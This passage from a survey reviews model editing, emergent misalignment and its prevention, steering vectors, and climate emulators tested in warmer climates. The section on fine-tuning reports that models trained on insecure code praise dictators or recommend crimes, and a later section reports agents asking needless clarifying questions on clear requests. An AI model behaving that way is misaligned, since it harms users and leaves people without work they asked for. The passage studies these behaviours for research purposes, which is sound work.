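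To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by changing one matrix. An MLP layer first turns its input into a vector of neuron activations, then multiplies that vector by a matrix W. ROME treats the vector as a key and the product as the value stored under it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. *Find the key k.* Run the model on short random texts that end in "The Space Needle", and average the neuron activations at the last token.
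2. *Find the value v.* Search for an output vector that makes the model continue with "Paris". A penalty keeps its continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to the originals.
3. *Write the pair into the matrix.* Replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

C records how keys are distributed in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. For any other key q, the output changes by

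(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

If C is the identity matrix, the edit does not affect a key at a right angle to k, and a key of the same length at 60 degrees to k gets half the change. The update therefore predicts that the edit will disturb other inputs whose keys are similar to k.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. The scores below are the percentage of prompts on which the model preferred the desired answer. For prompts about nearby subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, the desired answer is the original one.

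| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Nearby subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with small weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method Meng and colleagues tested that did well on both paraphrases and nearby subjects. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. Edits to the middle layers, where tracing had found the largest effects, generalised best. The researchers took this match as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

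### Whether the location matters

That match was between averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked it fact by fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at nine different layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers where that fact's trace is strong.

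The tracing results did not predict edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. For many facts, the trace peaked well outside the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit, yet the edits still worked.

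This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held for other measures of success and for less effective methods. Across five versions of the editing problem and four editing methods, the choice of layer to edit explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added little even for erasing a fact, where the fact's location would seem to matter most.

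Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing identifies which activations carry a fact while the model answers, whereas editing depends on where a change to the weights will best alter the answer. Layers add their outputs to a running total, so a strong enough edit in one layer can override another layer's contribution. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, which fits the weak link between tracing and editing within that range. The conjecture fits less well with successful edits at layers 1 and 25 of a 28-layer model.

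This reply leaves causal tracing intact as a description, but it also means that a successful edit can't confirm the description. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that such confirmation can be misleading. They used probes to choose the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, that best separated true answers from false ones in a 7-billion-parameter model. Adding a simple "truthful" direction at those heads worked far better than adding it at random heads. But when they optimised the edit for each location, random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were also enough on their own, though none of the five had stood out in the probes.

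Researchers now often use ROME without causal tracing, the step that was supposed to justify the method by locating where to edit, and it still works well enough. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to models' moral judgements, skips causal tracing and applies ROME at the default layer of a software library.

### Facts that should have changed too

A paraphrase is a mild test, because it still asks for the edited fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, asked about facts that follow from the edit. Suppose an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, then tests six things:

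- *Logic:* Prince is now also Nicholas's sibling.
- *Composition through the new object:* the professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's.
- *Composition through another subject:* the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Nicholas.
- *Aliases:* Prince Roger Nelson has the same new brother.
- *Preservation:* Prince's sister Tyka Nelson is still his sibling.
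- *Specificity:* Prince's mother is still the same person.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded on the edited fact, and only questions about facts the model knew before the edit. Average accuracy across the six tests was still 38% to 66%, depending on the model and editing method. Edits nearly always carried over to aliases, but for ROME on GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 26.5% on the logic test and about 38% on each composition test.

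ROME also scored only 37.6% on specificity, meaning that most of the tested facts that should have stayed the same did not. One possible reason is that the update's key depends on the subject and not on the question, so a question about Prince's mother retrieves the same altered value as one about his brother. Meng and colleagues had tested whether edits disturbed facts about other subjects, but this damage is to other facts about the same subject.

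The key-value account also implies that some consequences of an edit won't follow. If a model stores facts under their subjects, it retrieves Nicholas's siblings from the entry for "Nicholas", which an edit to the entry for "Prince" doesn't change. Meng and colleagues acknowledged this one-way storage as a limitation. The failures on logic therefore don't refute the account of storage, but they show that ROME inserts an association without updating the rest of what the model would need to treat it as true.

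Cohen and colleagues tested a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put a sentence such as "Imagine that Prince's brother were Nicholas Carminowe" before each question. It beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. However, someone has to supply the sentence every time.

Researchers have made some progress in predicting which related facts will change when one fact is edited. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares the gradients for the original fact and a related one, which are the directions in which training on each fact would push the weights. The more similar the gradients, the more likely an edit to one fact is to carry over to the other. This predictor uses the model's internals but doesn't require anyone to identify a mechanism.

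Newer results are hard to compare with older ones. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 RippleEdits cases on several models, including LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. It scored only edits that passed an initial check, which left between 18 and 99 cases depending on the model and method. A method that passes the check only on easy edits can therefore look better than one that passes it on nearly all edits.

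### Facts that arrive too late

Questions such as "Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records?" are difficult even for an unedited model, because it has to identify Prince before it can look up his siblings, and it has a limited number of layers in which to do both. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found that, given prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", models identify the performer, John Lennon, in early layers and then work out the answer, Yoko Ono, in later ones. If the first step finishes too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact that the second step needs. The small transformers that failed to combine reserved facts had the same problem.

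This diagnosis suggests a repair called *back-patching*, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and runs the model onward from there. The representation of the identified performer then passes through the middle layers again. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one such copy produced the right answer.

The result counts as a success any case where at least one copy works, but there are many pairs of layers to try, and only someone who already knows the answer can tell which copy worked. The result is therefore better evidence for the diagnosis than for back-patching as a practical repair.

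### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Inserting a fact creates consequences that the rest of the network has to reflect, so removing an unwanted influence may be easier. Marks and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), using a method called SHIFT on a real version of the doctor-or-man ambiguity. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the training labels as well as profession did. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

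The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to find the features that most affect the classifier's answers on the training data. There were 67.
2. Have a person inspect each feature, using the texts that activate it and the words it makes more or less likely, and judge whether it is relevant to profession.
3. Ablate the features that are not. The researchers rejected 55, including some that promoted language associated with women.
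4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original biased data with those features still ablated.

Nobody used labeled biographies of male nurses or female professors to choose which features to remove, so the choice amounts to a prediction that the classifier will do better on such people once those features are gone. The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test set. The gender column gives the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, so 50 means the answers don't depend on gender.

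| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ablating 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The forecast was right. With retraining, SHIFT matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although its own training data contained no information about which signal was intended. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies each text by its similarity to a list of named concepts, was the closest competitor. The researchers gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

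The human judgements were also accurate. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced data, instead of human judgement, to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating those features gave the same overall accuracy, 88.5%, but lower accuracy on the worst-performing group.

This is one of the clearest cases of a mechanistic explanation improving behaviour under a known distribution shift, but the task was favourable, with a small model, two professions and an unwanted concept that anyone can recognise. The comparison also omits the simple alternative of deleting names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies. With a less familiar shortcut, a person inspecting the features might not know which to reject, and an autoencoder trained on the wrong data might have no feature for the shortcut.

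### Controlling what fine-tuning teaches

Fine-tuning can also teach a model more than its developers intended. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, some language models praise dictators or recommend crimes in reply to questions that have nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues, who discovered this *emergent misalignment* in 2025, got such replies 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Because the questions differ so much from the training data, they are a natural test for edits meant to control how a model generalises.

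*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, applies the idea behind SHIFT during training. Researchers find candidate directions with a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which finds where activations vary most. They read the texts that activate each direction and pick out the directions that represent unwanted concepts. Throughout fine-tuning, they remove the part of each activation that lies along those directions, so the model can't learn to rely on them. After fine-tuning, the model runs with nothing removed. Casademunt and colleagues reported that the method reduced misaligned answers tenfold without hurting performance on the training task.

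Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in the same year. Their method starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the vector is the difference between a model's average activations in responses that show the trait and in responses that don't. In *preventative steering*, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the trait, fine-tuning is less likely to build it into the weights.

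Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to predict the effects of fine-tuning. Shifts along a vector during fine-tuning correlated strongly with changes in the trait. By comparing training data with the vector, they could flag data likely to cause such a change before fine-tuning began, which can let a developer prevent a bad training run.

Later experiments support the idea that such directions contribute to misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) compared a 14-billion-parameter model's activations on identical answers under prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. The comparison identified a small set of directions before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them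 to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. That makes the 0.0% less impressive, because any method that stops the model from learning will also stop it from generalising badly. Nadaf also made three edits to the weights after fine-tuning, but the misaligned tendency remained after each one.

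In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) preserved more of what fine-tuning was meant to teach. They compared an 8-billion-parameter model before and after harmful fine-tuning to find sparse-autoencoder features that had changed, then selected those that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy with a penalty on moving those features in the harmful direction. If a harmful feature's activation rises from 2.0 in the original model to 2.5 in the new one, the penalty is 0.5² = 0.25, but there is no penalty if it falls to 1.5.

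Intervening on features found with bad financial advice also reduced misalignment when the harmful training data came from other domains, such as health and law. Averaged over six target domains, misalignment fell by 93%, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by 4.14%. With much longer fine-tuning, however, misalignment returned, apparently through other features or layers.

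Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) make the most useful comparison with simpler methods in *Inoculation Adapters*. They point out that many earlier tests favour any method that limits generalisation, because the model is supposed to learn, for example, bad medical advice but not broader misalignment. They therefore used training data with two traits that both generalise, one wanted and one unwanted. In one case, the data combined answers in French with dangerous advice about extreme sports, and the goal was a harmless model that spoke French on every subject.

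Riché and colleagues' baselines included *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add a sentence to the prompt during fine-tuning, instructing the model to show the unwanted trait, and remove it afterwards. On average across nine such tests, inoculation prompting and preventative steering gave the best trade-offs among the existing methods. Concept ablation fine-tuning did less well, as did a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on neutral text. Their own method, which trains a removable add-on to supply the unwanted trait, did best. The confidence intervals are wide, so the order of the methods is uncertain.

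Interpretability helped more when a prompt could not produce the unwanted trait, for example because the model refused to write hate speech. In three such tests, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, concept ablation was slightly better, and preventative steering succeeded in two of them. Inoculation prompting also left more accidental triggers, which are prompts that resembled the training instruction and brought the trait back.

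### When one direction has different effects

Adding the same kind of vector to a trained model's activations while it generates text can steer the model. An average improvement can hide large differences between prompts. For example, a vector that raises a score by 2 on 70 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 30 still raises the average by 1.1.

Tan and colleagues documented this problem in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). A vector's effect varied widely between inputs of the same kind, and on some inputs it was the opposite of what was intended. Part of the variation came from biases unrelated to the concept. Many vectors still worked when the prompt changed, but for several concepts a reasonable rewording made them fail. Lee and colleagues cite these results in arguing that steering with sparse-autoencoder features is not yet reliable enough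 for debugging models.

This is consistent with the successes in fine-tuning. Training combines the effects of thousands of examples, so a direction may only need to be right on average, whereas steering a single answer requires it to be right for that prompt. Persona vectors could therefore be useful for shaping training even if they are poor at correcting individual replies.

### Which edits carry over

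The successful edits mostly removed or blocked an influence that many inputs shared. Gender features affected the answer for every biography, and the persona directions affected answers on many subjects. But a new fact about Prince has consequences stored under other names, which ROME doesn't change. Timing also mattered. Interventions during training let the remaining weights adapt, while Nadaf's edits to a finished model failed. More precise localisation did not reliably produce better edits.

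Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tried to predict when it would. They studied agents that ask needless questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft the user means, even though there is only one. Four of the five models asked such questions in more than 80% of cases where the request was clear.

In each of five models, the researchers found a direction in the activations that separated asking from acting. They then moved the activations along it at two strengths, on episodes not used to find it. The stronger setting, which pushed activations beyond their usual values, turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions. The milder setting did so for 12% to 20% in four models and 75% in the fifth, while random directions at that setting had practically no effect.

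They then made the change permanent by fine-tuning on corrected examples. In one version they trained only the layers where the direction had worked, and in the other they trained all layers on the same data. A model passed if it needed far fewer corrections, still asked for clarification when a request was really ambiguous, and lost little general ability.

In Qwen2.5-3B, the localised version passed all three main runs, while ordinary fine-tuning failed all three because it suppressed too many legitimate questions. In the other four models, ordinary fine-tuning passed nine of ten runs, while the localised version failed in three models and gave unstable results in the fourth. All the test episodes came from the same small artificial environment as the training episodes, so even the success in Qwen2.5-3B is weak evidence about other kinds of task.

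Before testing further models, Zavattari and colleagues wrote down a rule to predict where localised training would do better, based on how closely the asking direction aligned with a direction for the style of the reply. The rule failed on the first new model family. A revised rule, based on the depth of the layers where the direction worked, also failed. As they had agreed beforehand, they did not fit a third.

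## Climate emulators tested in warmer climates

A climate emulator is a neural network trained to reproduce a physics-based climate model, or the observed weather, with a small fraction of the computation such a model needs. People want to use emulators to study future climates warmer than any in the observed record, so there are no observations to check the results against. But if the emulator was trained to imitate a physics-based model, researchers can run that model in the warmer climate and compare the two. This test is valid even if the physics-based model is wrong about the real climate, because the emulator's task is to match the model.

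### Two standard experiments

In the first experiment, researchers raise the sea surface temperature everywhere by 4°C and leave carbon dioxide unchanged. Physics-based models agree on much of the response, including that land warms more than the sea because its surface is drier, and that global rainfall rises by about 3% per degree Celsius of warming.

The second test quadruples carbon dioxide in a single step and lets the ocean respond. The stratosphere, the layer above the weather, cools within weeks, while the ocean takes years to warm. In SHiELD, a version of the US government's weather model, the stratosphere's average temperature fell from about 222.5 K to 215 K in 60 days.

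These experiments separate the effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide, which normally change together. The sea is too warm for the carbon dioxide level in the first experiment and too cold in the second.

### Why the Ai2 emulator failed both

The Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE), from the Allen Institute for AI, takes the state of the atmosphere on a grid of roughly 100 km and predicts the state six hours later. Repeating this step simulates years or decades. *ACE2* (Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version, which takes sea temperature and carbon dioxide as inputs and accurately reproduced the global temperature trends of the past 80 years. The paper also reports that the emulator did not respond entirely realistically when only one of these two inputs changed. Warming the sea uniformly in the emulator warmed the air over it only slightly and cooled the land.

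The emulator shows the same weakness in a milder test. When it was given observed sea temperatures from 1979 onwards, with carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level, its near-surface air warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020. That is too little, because the warming of the sea should determine most of the warming of the air in such a run.

*ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes a version coupled to a simple ocean and trained on settled climates with one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. The model accurately reproduced the settled climate at three times that level, which was not in its training data. But after an abrupt quadrupling, it moved almost at once towards the final climate, which the lower atmosphere reached in about 90 days and the stratosphere in less than 15. Rainfall initially dropped by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times as much as in SHiELD. Most of this drop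 was a side effect of a built-in correction that balances the global water budget, which reduced rainfall because the air became moister so quickly.

*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) traces both failures to the training data. Sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together in the historical data, and in the settled climates each level of carbon dioxide came with its own sea temperature. The data therefore did not determine how much of the warming to attribute to each, as with the network whose two inputs are always equal in training. If an emulator attributes too much to carbon dioxide, warming the sea alone will have too little effect, and quadrupling carbon dioxide alone will have too much. This fits both failures but doesn't explain why the land cooled instead of warming too little.

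Clark and colleagues diagnosed the problem from the data and the physics, and they proposed a remedy without looking for the weights in the network that link carbon dioxide to temperature.

### Varying the two inputs independently

If the correlation is the problem, training data without it should help. Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD nine times for five years each. In every run the sea warmed by 1 K per year, while carbon dioxide changed at random every 30 days according to

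X = 2ⁿ · X₀,

where X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level and n is a random number between −2 and 2. With X₀ at four times the 1997 level, n = 1 gives eight times that level and n = −2 gives the 1997 level itself. A warm sea therefore occurred with both high and low carbon dioxide.

They then trained eight emulators, varying whether the training data included the random runs and whether the emulator had an energy constraint. Each of the four combinations had two emulators, which differed in their random starting weights. Every emulator was trained on 90 simulated years, so those with the random runs did not have more data. The energy constraint adds the same small temperature correction everywhere after each six-hour step, so that the atmosphere's total energy changes by the amount that flows in or out (plus a small constant that accounts for SHiELD's imbalance).

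| Random runs in training | Energy constraint | Sea warmed by 4 K | Carbon dioxide quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Large errors | Responds too fast |
| No | Yes | Large errors | Slower, but still too fast |
| Yes | No | Accurate | Matches SHiELD |
| Yes | Yes | Accurate | Matches SHiELD |

With both the random runs and the constraint, the typical error in the pattern of warming was 0.22 K when the sea was 4 K warmer. The constraint made no clear difference in that experiment. When carbon dioxide was quadrupled, the constraint helped only the emulators trained without the random runs, and it did not help them enough. One of those still had not settled into the right climate after ten years. Emulators trained on the random runs roughly conserved energy without being constrained to.

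In SHiELD, quadrupling carbon dioxide reduces the sunlight reflected over the oceans, mainly because there are fewer clouds. The new emulator also matched the size and location of this reduction, even though it has no explicit variable for clouds.

These results support the diagnosis, since a change that removes the supposed cause also removed the failures. They are weaker evidence that the emulator can now handle unfamiliar climates, because the remedy works largely by bringing the shift into the training distribution. The random runs include uniformly warmed seas and sudden jumps in carbon dioxide, so both experiments are much closer to the new training data than to the old.

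It also requires a physics-based model that can produce such data, because the real atmosphere has only one history, in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together. Other influences, such as methane and aerosols, would need simulations of their own. The new emulator did well in both experiments but was not always stable. In one of four 1,000-year runs, the simulated stratosphere suddenly lost nearly all its water in year 506, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years. Clark and colleagues don't know why, though their ablations suggest that neither the random runs nor the constraint was the main cause.

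The correlation may not be the only reason for the original failures. Clark and colleagues cite work by Henn and others on emulators trained only on historical weather, without carbon dioxide as an input. Some of them responded more realistically to a warmer sea than a version of ACE trained in the same way. None of these emulators could attribute warming to carbon dioxide, so network design probably matters too.

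### Rain that changed in the wrong direction

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, kept the training data and changed the network. They used an older version of ACE that does not take carbon dioxide as an input. At each six-hour step, a physics-based program calculated how much the extra carbon dioxide would heat or cool each layer of air, and they added the result to the emulator's temperatures. The extra heating in the lower atmosphere was about 0.1 K a day, much less than the heating and cooling from ordinary weather.

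Rain should decrease in the first weeks of this experiment. The atmosphere loses heat by radiation and regains most of it when water vapour condenses into rain. Extra carbon dioxide reduces the loss, so less condensation is needed to balance it. The original ACE produced more rain instead. It also produced less evaporation, which is inconsistent with more rain because evaporation supplies the water.

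Mahesh and colleagues suspect that the network learned a spurious correlation between warmth and rain, because the tropics are warmer and rainier than the rest of the world. Its architecture combines information from the whole globe to predict rain in any one place. In training, the air often warmed by more than 0.1 K a day in some region, but never everywhere at once.

They therefore added a small network that predicts rain and evaporation from only a three-by-three patch of grid cells, and a second local network that helps predict temperature, wind and moisture. After training on the same data, the modified emulator got the direction and size of the global response right. Versions with only the constraints that conserve water and dry air got the size wrong, and one also got the direction wrong.

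Mahesh and colleagues also devised a test with an answer that one can calculate by hand. Heat every layer of the lower atmosphere by 1 K a day and cool every layer of the stratosphere by the same amount:

1. The cooling cancels the heating of an equal mass of air just below. This leaves a net heating of the air between pressures that differ by 985 − 2 × 139 = 707 hectopascals, which is about 7,210 kg of air above each square metre.
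2. Heating that much air by 1 K a day takes about 84 watts per square metre. Because the sea temperature is fixed, the heat that the surface supplies through evaporation and direct contact must fall by the same amount.
3. About 81% of that supply comes from water that evaporates and later condenses, so heating from condensation must fall by about 68 watts per square metre.
4. Dividing by the energy that each kilogram of water releases gives 2.60 mm less rain a day, or 2.27 mm if it all falls as snow.

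For heating of 0.1 K a day, the expected drop is a tenth of this. The modified ACE fell within the range, but the original did not. The test needs no physics-based simulation for comparison, so researchers can apply it to other emulators with little computation.

The guess about warmth and rain is about how the network computes its output, so it is closer to a mechanistic explanation than Clark and colleagues' diagnosis. But Mahesh and colleagues made this guess after seeing the failure, and they tested it by training a different network, without checking whether the original one predicts rain this way. They also chose among designs using two simulated years of the response to quadrupled carbon dioxide. The results for halved, doubled and eightfold levels are a fairer test because no design choice used them. All the runs lasted only a month, with the sea temperature fixed.

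### Three emulators in a sea 2 K warmer

*The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (Zhang and Merlis, 2025) gives more evidence about the role of architecture. Zhang and Merlis warmed the sea by 2 K in three models trained on historical weather and compared them with a physics-based model, AM4. They used 2 K instead of the usual 4 K to stay closer to the training data. The three models were ACE2; NVIDIA's cBottle, which generates a state of the atmosphere for given sea temperatures without stepping through time; and NeuralGCM, a hybrid that solves the physical equations for large-scale air movement and uses neural networks for the rest.

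| Model | Land | High above the tropics | Heaviest tropical rain, change per kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2 | Warms in some places, cools in others | Too little extra warming | +3.1% |
| cBottle | Warms too little | Too little extra warming | +4.5% |
| NeuralGCM | Warms more than the sea | Extra warming | +3.8% |
| AM4 | Warms more than the sea | Extra warming | +4.6% |

NeuralGCM matched AM4 best on temperature, perhaps because both solve the equations of air movement, although NeuralGCM was also trained differently from the other two emulators. Its errors included too much cooling in the stratosphere, and some of its runs became unstable.

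In cBottle, making the sea 2 K warmer everywhere caused the planet to absorb more energy than it lost, which would cause runaway warming if the sea could respond. The model was stable when Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of the sea. Its training data include patches of warm water, for example during El Niño, but no sea that is 2 K warmer everywhere.

All three models got the increase in average rainfall about right, which surprised Zhang and Merlis. They attribute this to the necessary relationships already being present in today's weather, where warmer air can hold more water vapour and moister air produces more rain. To check this, they plotted tropical rainfall against the amount of water vapour overhead. In today's climate, rain increases sharply above about 50 mm of water vapour. This threshold rises in a warmer climate, but in some of the emulators it rose too little, which makes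 average rainfall too high. All three also produced too little additional rain at the highest moisture levels, which makes the average too low. Because these errors partly cancelled, the roughly correct average was poor evidence that the models had the underlying relationship right, and the errors might not cancel in the same way under a different kind of warming.

### Making warm air look like cold air

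Researchers met the same problem years earlier in networks that replace only one part of a climate model. A typical model's grid cells are 50 to 100 km wide, too large to simulate individual clouds, so the model needs a separate rule for how rising moist air heats and dries its surroundings. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine, 2018) describes a network trained to supply this rule, using simulations of an ocean-covered planet with finer cloud models inside each grid cell. The climate model ran stably for years with this network.

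When the sea was 4 K warmer, the tropical rain belt blurred and unrealistic patterns appeared. A network trained only on the warmer planet did well at the equator of the cooler one but failed at the poles, where temperatures were lower than any in its training data. A network trained on both climates worked in both and at the temperatures between them, but it could not extrapolate far beyond them.

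In 2018, O'Gorman and Dwyer found a similar failure in the tropics when they tested a random forest, another machine-learning method, in a climate 6.5 K warmer. This was predictable from the method, because a random forest responds to an unfamiliar input with the outputs it learned for the most similar training examples. It therefore treats extreme heat like the warmest conditions in its training data.

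Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, avoid extrapolation by rescaling the inputs so that warm and cold climates look alike. The most important change replaces specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, with relative humidity:

relative humidity = specific humidity / specific humidity at saturation.

Near sea level, a kilogram of air can hold about 22.5 g of water vapour at 27 °C and about 28.5 g at 31 °C. It might contain 18 g at 27 °C in today's climate and 22.8 g at 31 °C in a climate 4 K warmer. Air at 27 °C can't hold 22.8 g, so that value is outside the training data of a network trained where the air never gets warmer than that. But dividing the water vapour by the maximum the air can hold gives the network an input of 0.8 in both climates. An earlier paper, *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*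 (2020), had tried this rescaling after some trial and error.

Beucler and colleagues also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, and rescaled the heat that evaporation carries from the surface. They trained networks on an ocean planet 4 K colder than the reference climate and tested them on one 4 K warmer. The table gives mean squared errors, in W²/m⁴. "Regularised" networks used dropout and batch normalisation, two standard additions that often improve generalisation.

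| Model | Same climate | 8 K warmer | Planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Network, raw inputs, regularised | 205 | 3,225 | 258 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| Network, rescaled inputs, regularised | 198 | 483 | 224 |

Rescaling cut the error in the warmer climate by about 80% without making the network worse in the climate it was trained on. In the tropics of the warmer climate, rescaling humidity alone reduced the error by a factor of five to ten. With all three rescalings, the error there was within about 25% of the error of a network trained in the warmer climate.

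Accuracy in the training climate was again a poor guide to accuracy in the warmer one. The network with raw inputs was much more accurate than linear regression in the training climate, but had nearly three times linear regression's error in the warmer climate. The best remedy also depended on the shift. Regularisation cut the raw-input network's error by about three quarters on the planet with continents, but increased it by about half in the warmer climate.

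Beucler and colleagues partly predicted the success of rescaling, reasoning from physics and from how the inputs' distributions change with warming. They chose among possible rescalings by testing them on a planet 4 K warmer than the training climate, then confirmed the choice on the one 8 K warmer. Afterwards, they examined the trained networks with SHAP, one of the attribution methods that can be misleading about how a model would respond to changes. The SHAP results suggested that the rescaled network's heating at a given height depended mainly on conditions near that height, while the raw network's depended on conditions throughout the lower atmosphere. This resembles Mahesh and colleagues' finding that a more local network generalised better, but an analysis of internals did not predict the failure in either case.

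*CERA* (2025), a later framework for the same problem, uses Beucler and colleagues' rescaled inputs as its standard of comparison.

### Oceans under new conditions

Ocean emulators fail in a similar way. In *Transfer Learning for Emulating Ocean Climate Variability across CO2 forcing*, Dheeshjith, Subel and colleagues (2024) trained three types of network on the surface of a simulated pre-industrial ocean. All three produced an ocean that was too cold almost everywhere when given winds and air temperatures from a simulation with doubled carbon dioxide.

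A little training data from the warmer climate considerably reduced the best network's error. On six test years in which carbon dioxide had risen past double its original level, the network's typical temperature error was 0.63 °C without further training, 0.52 °C after training on 40 days from the doubled-carbon-dioxide simulation, and 0.37 °C after training on 1,000 days. Its error on the pre-industrial ocean was 0.33 °C. The first 40 days removed the general cold bias but introduced some warm errors in the Southern Ocean.

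Even before this extra training, the emulators tracked El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, with a correlation of at least 0.97 in the doubled-carbon-dioxide simulation. This may not show that they had learned how the ocean works, because much of the El Niño index can be inferred directly from the inputs. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) compared an ocean emulator with baselines that infer the ocean's state from the winds and heat at its surface, without any memory of earlier states. A simple linear baseline reproduced the index with a correlation of 0.90.

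Subel and Zanna's main test was the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when Earth's different orbit changed the timing and strength of the seasons. Almost all temperatures and salinities then were within the range of the pre-industrial training data, but they occurred in different patterns. The test therefore shows whether an emulator can handle new combinations of familiar values, separately from new extremes.

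In the top 500 m of the Pacific, the emulator reproduced the pattern of seasonal change with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.13 and 0.27 for the two baselines. But the changes were only 66% as large as they should have been. An emulator trained on the mid-Holocene and tested in both climates performed similarly, with a correlation of 0.89 and changes 72% as large as they should have been. When each emulator ran in the climate it was trained on, the difference between them was almost exactly the right size, so the weak response came from moving to a new climate.

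Subel and Zanna used a copy of the pre-industrial emulator saved early in training because later copies responded less accurately to the new climate. The emulator's response to all the changed inputs together was close to the sum of its responses to each one separately. Someone could therefore predict its response to a new combination by testing the inputs one at a time, without looking inside the network.

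### Forecasting the failures

Researchers discovered the main failures by running the experiments, and explained them afterwards. Nobody used a network's internals to forecast ACE's cooling land, its jump after carbon dioxide quadrupled, its increase in rain or the cold oceans, although researchers have since begun to study what emulators represent internally. Knowledge of the training data supported some expectations. For example, Clark and colleagues did not expect *ACE2-SOM* to work with historical sea temperatures, because many of these were colder than any in its training data. The clearest successful forecasts were about remedies, such as training on independently varied inputs or rescaling humidity.

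Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, propose a way to forecast failures from outputs alone. They argue that uniform warming of the sea is unrealistic, because real warming varies by place, and that the seasons provide a natural distribution shift already in the data. Training a network on winters and testing it on summers exposes it to warmer, moister air governed by the same physics.

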